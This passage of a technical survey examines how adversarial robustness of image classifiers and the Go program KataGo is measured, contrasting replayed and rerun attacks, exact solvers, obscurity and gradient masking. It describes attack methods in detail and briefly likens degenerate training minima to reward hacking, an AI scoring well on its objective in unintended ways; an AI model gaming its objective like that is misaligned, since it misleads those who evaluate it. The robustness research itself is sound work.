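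Even so, the second attack must have used new images, at least for the two smaller retraining sets. A label can change under attack only if the network misclassifies the clean image or the attacked one, so the share of changed labels cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. With 9,000 stored images, the network misclassified 9.5% of clean photographs and 13.4% of the prepared adversarial ones. The prepared images could therefore have changed at most 22.8% of the labels, but the reported ratio is 26%. With 12,500 images, the maximum is 20% and the reported ratio is 24%.

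An old generator can produce a new perturbation from a new random input pattern, which would fit both the numbers and the explanation. In that case, the numbers measure how well the defence works against further perturbations from the old generator, not against an attacker who trains a new one.

*Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) describes an experiment that did train the generator again. In each of 20 rounds, the experimenters trained a generator against the current classifier and then retrained the classifier on the generator's output. They reasoned that if this were a real defence, the classifier's error on adversarial images should approach zero over many rounds. After each retraining, the classifier got nearly all the existing adversarial images right, but the success of new attacks fell by only 25% between the first round and the last. The generator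 differs from the one Thakur and colleagues used, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the small decline makes it doubtful that 13% is the best a retrained generator could do.

### Attacks that have no budget

The 99% for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner is also weak evidence, in this case about the network's robustness. Since neither attack has a budget, both reach nearly 100% on almost any network, robust or not. Thakur and colleagues ran Carlini-Wagner with the hardest target, the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability, and it still reached 99%.

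Retraining can only show up in the size of the perturbations. Let $s_n$ be the size of the perturbation that the attack needed to change the label of image $n$. The fooling ratio at a budget $\rho$ is then

$$\mathrm{FR}(\rho) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[s_n \le \rho\big].$$

An attack without a budget gives this ratio for an unlimited $\rho$. Suppose that four images need perturbations of size 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that retraining makes each of them 40% larger. With no budget, the ratio is 100% both before and after retraining. With a budget of 3, it falls from 75% to 50%, because the third image now needs a perturbation of size 4.2.

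In the DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained several networks for five more passes on stored DeepFool images and then ran DeepFool again. The average perturbation, measured as a share of the image's $L_2$ norm, grew by about 50% on MNIST. For a CIFAR-10 network called Network in Network, it grew by about 40%, from 2.3% to roughly 3.2%. Retraining on stored images therefore made these networks harder to attack, which the fooling ratio would not have shown, though a perturbation of 3.2% is still small.

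In the same experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also retrained on fast gradient sign images instead of DeepFool images. Robustness fell in some cases, and Network in Network's error on clean images rose from 11.5% to 21.2%. They suspected that the gradient sign perturbations were too large. To check, they doubled and tripled the DeepFool perturbations before retraining, and the benefit shrank. On MNIST, a large enough change can turn a 1 into something that looks like a 7, so the network was learning from wrong labels.

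Thakur and colleagues' networks may have become more or less robust in the same way. Their paper doesn't report perturbation sizes for the second attack, so its two 99% figures show only that adversarial images still existed at some distance.

### Repeated rounds with universal perturbations

Universal perturbations have a fixed budget, so measuring the fooling ratio again after retraining is more informative. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured a fall from 93.7% to 76.2% on the ImageNet classifier VGG-F when they reran the attack at the original limit of 10 out of 255. Before retraining, they computed ten universal perturbations. Each training photograph had an even chance of receiving one of the ten or staying clean. They scaled the perturbation for each photograph to the smallest strength that fooled the network, because adding it at full strength led to more overfitting. After five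 passes, they computed a new perturbation for the retrained network.

They then repeated the procedure with ten new patterns and five more passes, and a new perturbation fooled the network on 80.0% of images. Further rounds never lowered the rate below the 76.2% reached after the first round.

One likely reason is that a network has many universal perturbations. On GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five of them from the same images in different orders. No two had a normalised inner product above 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. Ten stored patterns cover little of such a set. The network may also have lost robustness to the first ten while training on the second ten, since the procedure as described does not mix the old patterns back in.

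*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) addresses this second problem with fictitious play, a procedure from game theory. In each round, each side looks for the best response to an even mixture of all the opponent's past moves, so the classifier keeps facing old perturbations along with new ones. Strict fictitious play would also require the defender to store every past classifier and use them all at test time, so the paper uses a less demanding approximation.

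Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, dropped the separate rounds. They kept one perturbation $\delta$ and updated it after every small batch of training images, alternating with updates to the network's parameters $w$:

$$\min_{w} \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l(w, x_i+\delta).$$

Here $l$ is the loss on one image. The maximum is outside the average because all images share one perturbation, whereas in ordinary adversarial training it is inside because each image gets its own. The update to $\delta$ is a single gradient step, so this training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

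Shafahi and colleagues tested the result by computing a new universal perturbation, with a budget of 8 out of 255, against each trained CIFAR-10 network.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a new universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Adversarial training with a perturbation per image (projected gradient descent) | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal, updated with the ADAM optimiser | 94.3% | 91.6% |
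| Universal, updated with the gradient's sign | 93.5% | 91.8% |

The new attack lowered the best network's accuracy by less than two points. On ImageNet, the same training raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an older classifier, from 3.9% to 42.0% under a new universal perturbation, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 56.4% to 49.5%.

These results are far better than the 76.2%. The difference is probably due in part to a perturbation that changes throughout training. But Shafahi and colleagues also trained their networks on perturbed images from the start, and for much longer than five passes, so the experiments cannot show how much each cause contributed.

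The protection against universal perturbations also carries over poorly to attacks computed for each image separately. Shafahi and colleagues trained one network with the gradient's sign and another with ADAM, and the two looked equally robust to universal perturbations. Under projected gradient descent run on each image, the first kept an accuracy of 17.2% and the second kept 2.6%. A rerun can therefore support a claim only about the kind of attack that the evaluator ran.

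### Ten rounds of training without a rerun

Researchers do not always repeat the attack when they repeat the training. Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, retrained classifiers on adversarial data for up to ten rounds and cut the fooling ratio from about 70% to about 20%. Their data come from particle physics, where researchers train classifiers on simulated collisions and then apply them to real ones. Physicists check a simulation by comparing the distribution of each measured feature, and the correlations between features, with real data. The attack, CONSERVAttack, changes simulated collisions to make the classifier err while keeping these statistics almost the same. The limit on its changes therefore applies to the whole dataset, and a single collision may change a lot.

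Bechtle and colleagues trained ten networks to separate Higgs boson events from background. The networks differed only in their random starting values. The researchers attacked each network, which produced ten sets of adversarial events. The average fooling ratio was 89% when each set was tested on the network it was computed for, and about 70% when every network was tested on all ten sets. The second average includes each network's own set. If those sets averaged 89%, the other nine sets for each network averaged about 68%.

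Each round of retraining added a new batch of adversarial events and kept all the earlier ones. Bechtle and colleagues computed every batch against that run's initial network, changing the attack settings each time. They call this adversarial training, but it is closer to retraining on stored images because no attack targeted the network's current state. The test events also came from the initial networks, so the retrained networks were never attacked directly. The final fooling ratio was about 20%, or 15% with the best round chosen for each run. It combines results on old events made against the network's own initial version with results on events transferred from nine other networks.

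Bechtle and colleagues say they made this choice because networks that withstand an attack with full access to them are very hard to build, and because errors in a simulation do not arise from knowledge of a classifier's parameters. The second reason is a good one for physics, where no opponent computes new gradients. But they also want to use the fooling ratio to help set an upper bound on the error that undetected flaws in the simulation could cause. The old events cannot provide that bound, because a new attack on the retrained network might find worse ones within the same statistical limits.

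### Go programs and newly trained opponents

Researchers have also run repeated attacks in the board game Go, where the attack is an opposing player and its win rate replaces the fooling ratio. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that was trained only to beat KataGo and usually did, although amateurs can beat this opponent. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the opponent's stones, then captures the ring. The researchers trained the opponent by having it play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to the gradients.

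KataGo's developer added positions from this "cyclic" attack to the program's training, and KataGo became immune to the original attacking program. The researchers then trained the attacking program further against the new version, for 1,155 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics chip), and the attacking program won 47% of 400 games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* notes that each point of win rate took more computing than before, and suggests that much more training of this kind might make exploiting KataGo require too much computing to be practical.

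Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The table compares earlier opponents with new ones. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and more visits make it stronger. The cost column gives the total computing used to train the new opponent, including any earlier opponents its training started from, as a share of the computing used to train the program it attacked.

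| Defended program | Win rate of an earlier opponent | Win rate of a new opponent | Cost of the new opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% (4,096 visits) | 9% |
| KataGo after nine extra rounds of attack and defence | about 3% (300 visits) | 59% (4,096 visits) | 26% |
| New program built on a vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) | 467% |

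The earlier opponent in the KataGo row had won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. After the developer added positions from that opponent to the training data, the opponent's win rate dropped to 3%. Tseng and colleagues needed only 293 more GPU-days to train an older opponent into one that won 75% of its games. Training KataGo had taken about 41,500 GPU-days.

For the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest opponent and training the opponent against the latest KataGo. Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the opponent it had trained on, and the last version also beat all the earlier opponents. The next opponent still won 59% of its games against that last version. Nearly all the new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack, with rings and inner groups of different shapes. KataGo had to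 learn to stop each variant separately, although people who know how to stop one can stop the others.

The defence made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play. The final defended version lost 66% of its games to the undefended original when both used the same amount of search.

Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a different type of network, to test whether KataGo's architecture caused the weakness. The attack's compute in that row is high relative to the compute used for training because the new program had received little training. They spent about 410 GPU-days adapting the original opponent to it and 563 training the program itself.

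An opponent that trains long enough seems to find a winning strategy every time, much as DeepFool eventually finds a perturbation, so the amount of computing it needs is more informative than whether it succeeds. Tseng and colleagues define a program's robustness partly as the least computing needed to train an opponent with a given win rate. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders against known opponents took 282 GPU-days, while training new attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The attackers' total was still well below the roughly 21,700 GPU-days used to train the original KataGo.

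### When a rerun fails for the wrong reason

A successful rerun proves that the retrained network has adversarial inputs within the attack's limits. A failed rerun is harder to interpret, because the algorithm may be poorly suited to the new network. A step size, starting point and stopping rule that worked on the original network may be poor choices after retraining. Some networks even learn during training to make a particular attack fail.

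In the Go experiments by Tseng and colleagues, the new opponents in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. But when the researchers played every opponent against every version, the opponent from round 9 beat all the versions, including those three. Without these extra games, the three versions would have looked robust. Tseng and colleagues think that the weak opponents had kept refining the first strategy that worked a little.

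The attacker's starting point may also affect the result. Tseng and colleagues trained two more opponents against the final version of KataGo, starting one from an early checkpoint of the original cyclic opponent and the other from the finished version. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. An evaluator who had only these two opponents would have concluded that more search nearly solves the problem. But the round 9 opponent, which had started from the round 8 opponent, still won 42% at 65,536 visits. Training could also stall for a long time and then suddenly succeed, as it did for the original cyclic opponent, so a flat win rate did not prove that further training would fail.

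Image attacks have the same weakness. The algorithm behind the 76.2% result builds its universal perturbation from many DeepFool steps. Shafahi and colleagues compared it with their own gradient method on undefended ImageNet networks, giving both ten passes over the same 5,000 images. The older algorithm reduced VGG16's accuracy to 36.0%, and theirs reduced it to 22.5%. On their best defended CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 93.5%, the older algorithm reduced accuracy to 93.3% and theirs to 91.8%. The 76.2% may therefore understate how vulnerable the retrained VGG-F still was.

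Perturbation size has the same problem as the fooling ratio. DeepFool may miss the smallest change that fools the network, so a larger average after retraining could come from a more robust network or from a less successful search. The gradient sign method's fall to 44.7% is ambiguous in the same way. Thakur and colleagues attribute it to the simplicity of the method, which takes a single step. They could have tested that explanation by running the iterated version on the same network with the same budget, but it was not among their four attacks.

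## Theory: why a low fooling ratio has two possible causes

A low fooling ratio on a defended network, such as the gradient sign method's 44.7%, can mean that fewer images have an adversarial version within the budget, or that the attack found fewer of the adversarial versions that exist. Telling the two causes apart requires a measure of the network that does not depend on any particular attack.

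### The true fooling ratio

The true fooling ratio is the share of test images that have at least one fooling point, meaning an adversarial example within the budget $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{FR}^*(h,\rho) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{some } x' \text{ has } d(x_n,x')\le\rho \text{ and } h(x')\ne h(x_n)\,\big].$$

An attack returns one altered version of each image. If that version is a fooling point, the image counts towards both the attack's ratio and the true one. If it isn't, the image may still have a fooling point that the attack missed. The fooling ratio of any attack that keeps to the budget is therefore a lower bound on the true ratio.

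A failed attack is inconclusive on its own. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which concerns attacks that paraphrase text, recommends reporting the search procedure alongside any failed attack. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives an example from MNIST. The network still labelled the worst image that projected gradient descent could make from a handwritten eight as an eight. An exact solver found another image within the same perturbation budget that the network labelled a two. That image lay in a corner of the allowed region where the gradients did not lead.

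Given enough time, exact solvers for networks built from piecewise-linear units either find a fooling point or prove that none exists. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compares such a solver with projected gradient descent. The four MNIST networks below have the same design, but each was trained to withstand a different $L_\infty$ budget. The errors include clean images that the network mislabels.

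| Budget | Clean error | Error found by projected gradient descent | Exact error | Missed by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0.27 points |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 1.14 points |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 3.09 points |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 9.76 points |

At the largest budget, perturbation could raise the error by 22.9 points over the clean error, but the attack raised it by only 13.1. Without the solver, an evaluator would have had no sign that the attack had missed the other 9.8 points.

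This method is impractical for large networks. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether a fooling point exists is NP-complete for networks of this kind, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They also found that the best result from a pool of seven ordinary attacks overestimated the exact distance to the decision boundary by only 2% to 5% on average. This is encouraging, but they could check it only on small networks.

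### Adversarial risk and obscurity

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap between the true and measured values a name. They define the true adversarial risk of a network $m_\theta$ as its average loss when every input takes its worst allowed form:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'), y)\Big].$$

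Here $N_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of allowed inputs around $x$, and the supremum is the highest loss in that set. Evaluators use a particular attack $f$ instead and report the surrogate risk:

$$\hat L(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)), y)\big].$$

The difference, $L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta, f)$, is the network's obscurity to that attack. If the loss is 1 for a changed label and 0 otherwise, $L(\theta)$ is the true fooling ratio and $\hat L(\theta, f)$ is the measured one. Obscurity is then the share of images that have a fooling point but for which the attack finds none.

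The error on ordinary test images is an unbiased estimate of the error on new ones, and a larger test set makes it more precise. The surrogate risk is biased downwards, and only a better attack, not a larger test set, can remove the bias.

Obscurity depends on both the network and the attack, so a defence can change it without removing any fooling points. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, show how much it can vary between networks. They compared AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, with the best results from a large pool of attacks. A score of 100% means that AutoAttack matched the pool at every budget. Under the $L_2$ distance, its score on 13 defended networks ranged from 93.7% to nearly 100%. If the whole pool missed something, AutoAttack falls further short of the best possible result than these scores indicate.

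Uesato and colleagues argue that obscurity is easier to reason about in advance than robustness. The evaluator can ask whether the attack would find fooling points if there were any. If the attack cannot differentiate through the defence, for example, the evaluator has reason to doubt that it would, even before running any experiment. The paper's tests with stronger attacks confirmed several such suspicions.

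### Splitting the fall into two parts

Let $h_0$ be the original network, $h_1$ the defended one, and $O_a(h)$ the share of images with a fooling point that attack $a$ misses on network $h$. By definition, $\mathrm{FR}_a(h) = \mathrm{FR}^*(h) - O_a(h)$. Subtracting this equation for $h_1$ from the same equation for $h_0$ gives

$$\mathrm{FR}_a(h_0) - \mathrm{FR}_a(h_1) = \underbrace{\mathrm{FR}^*(h_0) - \mathrm{FR}^*(h_1)}_{\text{fall in the true ratio}} + \underbrace{O_a(h_1) - O_a(h_0)}_{\text{growth in what the attack misses}} .$$

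Suppose an attack's measured fooling ratio falls from 95% to 40%. The true ratio may have fallen from 97% to 43% while the misses grew from 2% to 3%, in which case the defence caused nearly all of the measured fall. But the true ratio may have fallen only from 97% to 96% while the misses grew from 2% to 56%. It could even have risen to 99%, with misses of 59%. All three cases produce the same measured fall.

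A replay measures only the left side of the equation. The evaluator computed the stored images for $h_0$, and nobody has searched for fooling points of $h_1$, so a low fooling ratio could mean either that $h_1$ is robust or that its fooling points have moved.

A rerun with the same budget gives a second lower bound on the true fooling ratio. If the replay scores 10% and the rerun 60%, the replay missed fooling points for at least 50% of the images. The rerun can also miss some, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. If the perturbation size is unlimited, every image has a fooling point as long as the network uses more than one label. The true ratio then stays at 100%, so if the measured ratio falls when an attack such as Carlini-Wagner is replayed, the fall is entirely due to the attack missing more images.

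In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured the two parts separately, using distances instead of ratios. They trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units twice, once normally and once with the adversarial training method from Mądry's group. For ten digits and nine wrong labels each, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack and then used an exact solver to look for the smallest perturbation that produced the chosen label. The solver finished on both networks in 35 of the 90 cases.

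| Average over 35 cases ($L_\infty$) | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation found by Carlini-Wagner | 0.042 | 0.18 |
| Smallest possible perturbation | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| Average improvement by the solver | 12.3% | 11.2% |

After adversarial training, the smallest perturbation that could fool the network was about four times as large, and the attack's perturbations stayed roughly as close to that minimum as before. The defence had therefore made this network harder to fool, and had not just made the attack worse at finding small perturbations. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the smallest perturbation shrank, by 12.8% on average. The sample is very small and contains only cases that the solver could finish.

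An attack can miss more images at a fixed budget $\rho$ even if its perturbations stay equally close to the minimum size. If they are always 12% larger than necessary, the attack misses every image whose smallest fooling perturbation is between $\rho/1.12$ and $\rho$. A defence that pushes many images into that range increases the misses. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* reports this pattern for projected gradient descent, which was far more likely to fail when the smallest perturbation was close to the budget.

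### A linear example

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show both effects. Let it return one label when $w \cdot x$ is positive and the other when it is negative. If $w$ has length 1, the margin, which is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, is the absolute value of $w \cdot x$.

Take the original weights $w_0 = (1, 0)$, the retrained weights $w_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the input $x = (1, 0.5)$. The margin is 1 before retraining and $0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$ after it. For a linear classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the smallest perturbation exactly:

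$$r_* = -\frac{w\cdot x}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w .$$

This step goes straight to the boundary and stops there. DeepFool lengthens it by 2% to get across.

| Attack | Length of step | Altered input | $w_0 \cdot x'$ | $w_1 \cdot x'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change for $w_0$, plus 2% | 1.02 | (−0.02, 0.5) | −0.02 | 0.284 |
| Smallest change for $w_1$, plus 2% | 1.122 | (0.102, −0.173) | 0.102 | −0.022 |
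| Longer step along $w_0$ | 1.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.1 |

A negative number means that the attack succeeded. The first row is the replay. Its altered input fools the original classifier but leaves a margin of 0.284 under the retrained one, so the defence looks complete. The second row is the rerun, which succeeds with a step only 10% longer, so the real gain in robustness is 10%.

To fool the retrained classifier by replaying the old direction, the attacker needs a step longer than $1.1/0.8 = 1.375$, which is 37.5% longer than before. The larger margin accounts for a factor of 1.1, and the remaining factor of 1.25 arises because the old direction no longer leads straight to the boundary.

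Whether the defence worked for this input depends on the budget. With a budget of 1.05, the retrained classifier has no fooling point, so the failed replay reflects true robustness. With a budget of 1.2, a fooling point exists, but the replay misses it. The stored input and its score are the same in both cases.

The third attack is cruder than the first, and it survives the replay only because its step is almost 50% longer. An attack can therefore survive a replay because it overshoots rather than because it is good at finding fooling points. This matters for AdvFoolGen's results because that attack had no fixed budget.

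### Who moves first

An attacker who commits early has a disadvantage that no amount of planning can remove. Let $R(h,a)$ be the fooling ratio when the defender chooses network $h$ and the attacker chooses $a$, a plan that fixes an altered version of every image. Then

$$\max_a \min_h R(h,a) \;\le\; \min_h \max_a R(h,a).$$

On the left, the attacker commits first and the defender replies. On the right, the defender commits first. To see why the inequality holds, take any plan $a_0$ and any network $h_0$. The defender's best reply to $a_0$ does at least as well as $h_0$, and the attacker's best reply to $h_0$ does at least as well as $a_0$, so

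$$\min_h R(h,a_0) \le R(h_0,a_0) \le \max_a R(h_0,a).$$

Since this is true for every pair, it is also true for the best first move on each side.

The difference can be large. In an example from *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021), half of the data is at 0 with one label, and a quarter each is at −1 and 1 with the other label. The attacker can move each point by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers. One separates 0 from −1, and the other separates 0 from 1. Each misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered data.

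If the attacker sees the classifier first, the error rate is 100%. The attacker moves the points at 0 to the side the classifier labels differently from 0, so they get the wrong label, and moves the outer points to 0. If the attacker must commit first and always moves the points at 0 to 1, the defender picks the classifier that gives 0 and 1 the same label, so the moved points keep their correct label and the error rate is 50%. When both sides choose at random, the error rate is 75% whoever goes first.

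Meunier and colleagues proved that the gap closes in general, under mild conditions on the loss, when both sides can randomise. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues had already shown, in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), that without randomness the game has no equilibrium, meaning that at least one side would always want to change its choice. An ordinary network always gives the same image the same label, so the order of moves matters for most defences.

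In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a move and the other replies. Researchers have modelled adversarial attacks with either side moving first. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) has the classifier move first, as in the formula of Mądry's group. This order fits a published network that anyone can study for as long as it stays in use. *A Game Theoretical vulnerability analysis of Adversarial Attack* (2022) has the attacker move first, which fits altered photographs that a company has already copied.

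Replay follows the second order but handicaps the attacker further. The attacker on the left of the inequality anticipates the defender's reply, whereas stored images are usually optimized against the old network only. A poor replay score therefore doesn't show how well an attacker who moves first could do by preparing for retraining.

The defender's task is also computationally harder. An attacker has to find one fooling point, while a defender has to find parameters for which none exists. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding such parameters, even for a single input, is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class most theorists believe is strictly harder than NP. They suggest this helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. The proof concerns the worst case and uses specially constructed networks, so it does not establish how hard the task is for ordinary networks.

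### When a higher loss leaves the label unchanged

Gradient sign attacks usually raise the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the right label. An attack can find the highest loss within the budget and still leave the label unchanged, so some misses are not caused by a poor search.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two possible outputs. In a version with ten classes, the network gives one altered image a probability of 0.11 for the right label, 0.09 for one wrong label and 0.10 for each of the other eight. It gives a second altered image 0.49 for the right label and 0.51 for one wrong label. The first image has a cross-entropy loss of 2.21 and keeps its label, while the second has a loss of 0.71 and fools the network. An attack that maximises cross-entropy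 therefore chooses the first image.

If the correct label's probability, $p$, is above one half, no other label can have a higher probability, so a loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ means the network classifies the input correctly. If $p$ is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, some other label must have a higher probability, so a loss above $\ln K$ means the network misclassifies the input. Between these limits, the loss doesn't determine whether the classification is correct. The limits coincide when there are two classes, but the upper limit rises to 2.30 with ten classes and 6.91 with ImageNet's thousand.

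In *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) found signs of this in a real network. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with projected gradient descent and recorded how much the loss rose for each image. Some failed attacks raised the loss as much as successful ones did. In the ten failures with the largest increases, the network had spread its probability over several labels, and no wrong label dominated.

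They then tried 22 different losses. Accuracy was 61.9% when an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every cross-entropy attack, and 56.5% when the network had to do so under the attacks with all the losses. The mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole 5.4-point drop, because using 22 losses also meant many more attempts on each image. A fairer control would have restarted the cross-entropy attack until it had made as many attempts on each image.

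The remedy is to maximise the margin by which a wrong label beats the right one. For a network with output $f_\theta(x)_j$ for label $j$, Robey and colleagues solve

$$\max_{j \ne y}\; \max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon}\; \big[f_\theta(x+\eta)_j - f_\theta(x+\eta)_y\big].$$

The altered image fools the network if the maximum is positive, and no adversarial example exists within the budget if it is zero or negative. The attack runs a separate search for each wrong label and keeps the best result. On a network trained with projected gradient descent, ten steps of this attack reduced accuracy to 43.6%, compared with 45.9% for forty steps of the usual attack.

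The guarantee applies only if the search finds the true maximum, and gradient methods may not find it. On nine leading CIFAR-10 defences, the margin attack left accuracies 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than AutoAttack did, so it missed a few images that AutoAttack did not. Changing the objective removes the mismatch with the fooling ratio, but the attack can still fail to reach the maximum.

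## Experiments on networks trained against a weak attack

An attack can also fall short of the maximum because the defender trained the network against that attack. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the images that the attack currently produces. Sometimes it does this by changing the gradients so that the attack no longer finds damaging images. Rerunning the attack then gives a low fooling ratio, even though the network is still easy to fool.

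### Two minima of one training problem

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, described two very different minima that such training can reach. Suppose the defender trains with the fast gradient sign method, which turns each image $x$ into $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$, and arrives at a network $h^*$ with a very low loss on those images. At the first minimum,

$$L(h^*(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}), y) \approx \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(h^*(x'), y) \approx 0 .$$

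No image within the budget has a high loss, so the network is robust. At the second minimum,

$$L(h^*(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}), y) \ll \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(h^*(x'), y) .$$

The one-step images still have a low loss, but other images within the same budget have a high loss. Tramèr and colleagues call this minimum degenerate. The training loss can be equally low at a minimum where the network is robust, so the defender cannot use it to determine which kind the network has reached. Tramèr and colleagues relate the effect to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

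For example, suppose the input is a single number, 0, and the attacker can move it by up to 1. On the original network, the loss rises steadily from 0.1 at 0 to 3 at +1, so a one-step attack along the gradient reaches a loss of 3. Training might leave the loss at +1 unchanged but reverse the slope in a small region around 0. The one-step attack would then move the input to −1, where the loss is close to zero, and fail even though the loss at +1 is still 3.

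### Measurements on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the degenerate minimum in an Inception v3 network, an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained for *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). The training attack was a variant of the fast gradient sign method that takes one step towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, instead of one step away from the true label. The perturbation budget was 16 out of 256.

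| Measurement | Ordinary Inception v3 | After one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation ratio of the one-step attack | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average size of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Clean error | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Error under the direct one-step attack | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Highest error on one-step images from another network | 43.8% | 36.3% |

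The approximation ratio compares the loss that the one-step attack reaches with the highest loss within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that highest loss with an iterated attack, so the true ratios may be even lower. The low ratios did not arise because the loss became flat around each image. That would have shrunk the gradient, but the third row shows that the gradient grew, although it no longer pointed towards the damaging images.

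In the last two rows, the trained network made more errors on images transferred from another network than on images from a direct attack. The direct attack added 4.6 points to the clean error, while images made on Inception v4 added 14.3. A sound direct attack does at least as well as a transferred one, because an attacker with full access to a network can always try images made on another. On the ordinary network, the direct attack did much better than the transferred one.

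One-step images made on the ordinary Inception v3 gave an error of 35.6% on the trained one. This test is close to a replay, since the two networks share an architecture, and it was stronger than rerunning the attack on the trained network, which gave 26.6%. Thakur and colleagues found that the rerun was stronger, but they trained on a fixed set of stored images, whereas here every change to the network also changed the images it trained on.

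The training had also made the attack itself worse, rather than simply leading the network to memorise what its attacker did. Images made on the trained network were weak against other networks too. They caused an error of 31.1% on the undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for images made on the ordinary Inception v3.

### A random first step

If the misleading gradients are confined to the immediate surroundings of each image, an attacker can step out of them before computing anything. Tramèr and colleagues spend part of the budget, $\alpha$, on a random move and the rest on the gradient step:

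$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(h(x'), y)\big).$$

The attack still uses only one gradient. With half the budget used for a random step, the least-likely-label version raised the error of the trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. The error was therefore at least 38 percentage points higher than the plain rerun showed, and this difference is a lower bound on the network's obscurity to that attack.

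The random step even beat an attack that computes two gradients, which reached 58.3%. On the ordinary network, the two-gradient attack was stronger, reaching 86.3% compared with 80.0% for the random step. Near its images, the trained network's gradients were therefore less useful to an attacker than a random direction.

Adding a random first step improves the fast gradient sign attack, but training on the improved attack can still leave a network vulnerable to stronger ones. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way classified more than 90% of the improved attack's images correctly, but its accuracy was 18.0% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

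### Training images from other networks

The degenerate minimum exists because the network's parameters influence the attack as well as the classification. Ensemble adversarial training removes part of their influence on the attack. In each batch, the one-step images come either from the network in training or from one of several finished networks, chosen at random. The finished networks don't change, so training cannot weaken the images made from them.

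The table gives errors for four versions of Inception v3. The last column shows the highest error among 20 attacks that Tramèr and colleagues transferred from networks not used in training.

| Training | Clean error | Direct one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| One-step adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble, two finished networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
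| Ensemble, three finished networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

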